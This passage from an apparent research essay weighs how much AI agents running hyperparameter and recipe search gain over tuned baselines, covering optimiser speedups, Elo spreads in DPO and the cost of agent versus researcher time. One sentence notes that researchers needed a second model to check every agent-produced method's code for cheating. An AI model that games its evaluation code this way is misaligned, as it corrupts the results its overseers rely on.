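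In the optimiser studies, an apparent speedup of 52% fell to 3%, and claims of 100% fell to between 10% and 40%. In the middle column of the estimate, a gain of 158 Elo points over an inherited default falls to 38 points (24%) over a moderately tuned baseline and 14 points (9%) over a well-tuned one. The gains shrink by similar proportions in both cases, which is mildly reassuring. But the studies don't independently confirm the estimate, because loss and Elo are different scales and an optimiser is a new method, not a way of choosing settings.

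Two results suggest that gains do not always vanish. Xin's tuned advantage grew with model size, from about 10% of the untuned advantage at 1.9 million active parameters to 21% at 15 million, although these models are tiny and the larger two had one seed per setting. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) presents a variant of Muon that kept a 20% to 30% speedup over AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the gap widened in longer runs. Ordinary Muon's speedup in the same setting was about 10%, close to the earlier result. A better method can therefore beat a tuned baseline by a useful margin, so the fixed search space is the most questionable assumption in the estimate.

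Wen and colleagues found that optimisers' loss curves can cross several times while the learning rate falls, so a ranking taken partway through training can differ from the final one. They recommend comparing only finished runs. Early rankings were more reliable in DPO, at least for the smaller models.

### Objections

Someone who expects large gains from automation could fairly object that the estimate is too narrow, since agents can change the whole recipe and raise f* above any value in the tables. Agents can also depart from familiar methods when required to. In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model rated sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the researchers' ideas had scored 36 and 41.

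This objection is correct, and the table doesn't bound what recipe search could achieve. But people can change recipes too. Without a comparison of people and agents on equal terms, a large estimate for recipe search is a forecast of what agents will invent, and the spread of DPO results can't support it.

Another objection is that labour matters more than scores, so an agent that only equals a person could still be worth using because its time costs much less. For a sweep of 16 configurations at 4 billion parameters, training costs about $3,200 and evaluation another $1,300 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume. If the sweep also takes ten hours of a researcher's attention, that adds $1,500 at Chen and colleagues' rates. Replacing those hours with 48 hours of an agent's time, which cost about $190, lowers the total from $6,000 to $4,700, a saving of roughly a fifth.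 At 14 billion parameters the saving would be about a sixth, because the GPUs cost more while the researcher's hours cost the same.

So the saving is real even if the model is no better, and a short-staffed team may value the ten hours well above their price. Most of the saving doesn't need an agent, though, since an ordinary search program can launch the runs and collect the scores without model fees. Four of the people Owen interviewed worried about reliability and pointed out that checking an AI system's work could use up the hours it saved. Those interviews date from 2024 and today's agents are far more capable, but Chen and colleagues still needed a second model to check every method's code for cheating.

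The leading laboratories don't publish their sweeps, so it is also unclear which row of the table applies to them. They may have tuned so thoroughly that even 14 points is too generous. They may equally well change models and data so often that each new combination gets only a handful of runs, which would put them in the moderately tuned row. Open projects make the second possibility believable, because even experienced people ran a small search of five learning rates. A laboratory could find its own row with fairly little compute by giving a search program the model and data from a finished project and comparing the result with its own.

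The weakest input is probably the 295-point spread, which sets the scale of every Elo gain except the smallest. It comes from one model on one dataset, and Mahadik and colleagues cite it as an example of how wide the gap can get, so other models may well vary less. If the spread were half as wide but had the same shape, the middle gain for a moderately tuned team would fall from 38 points to 19.
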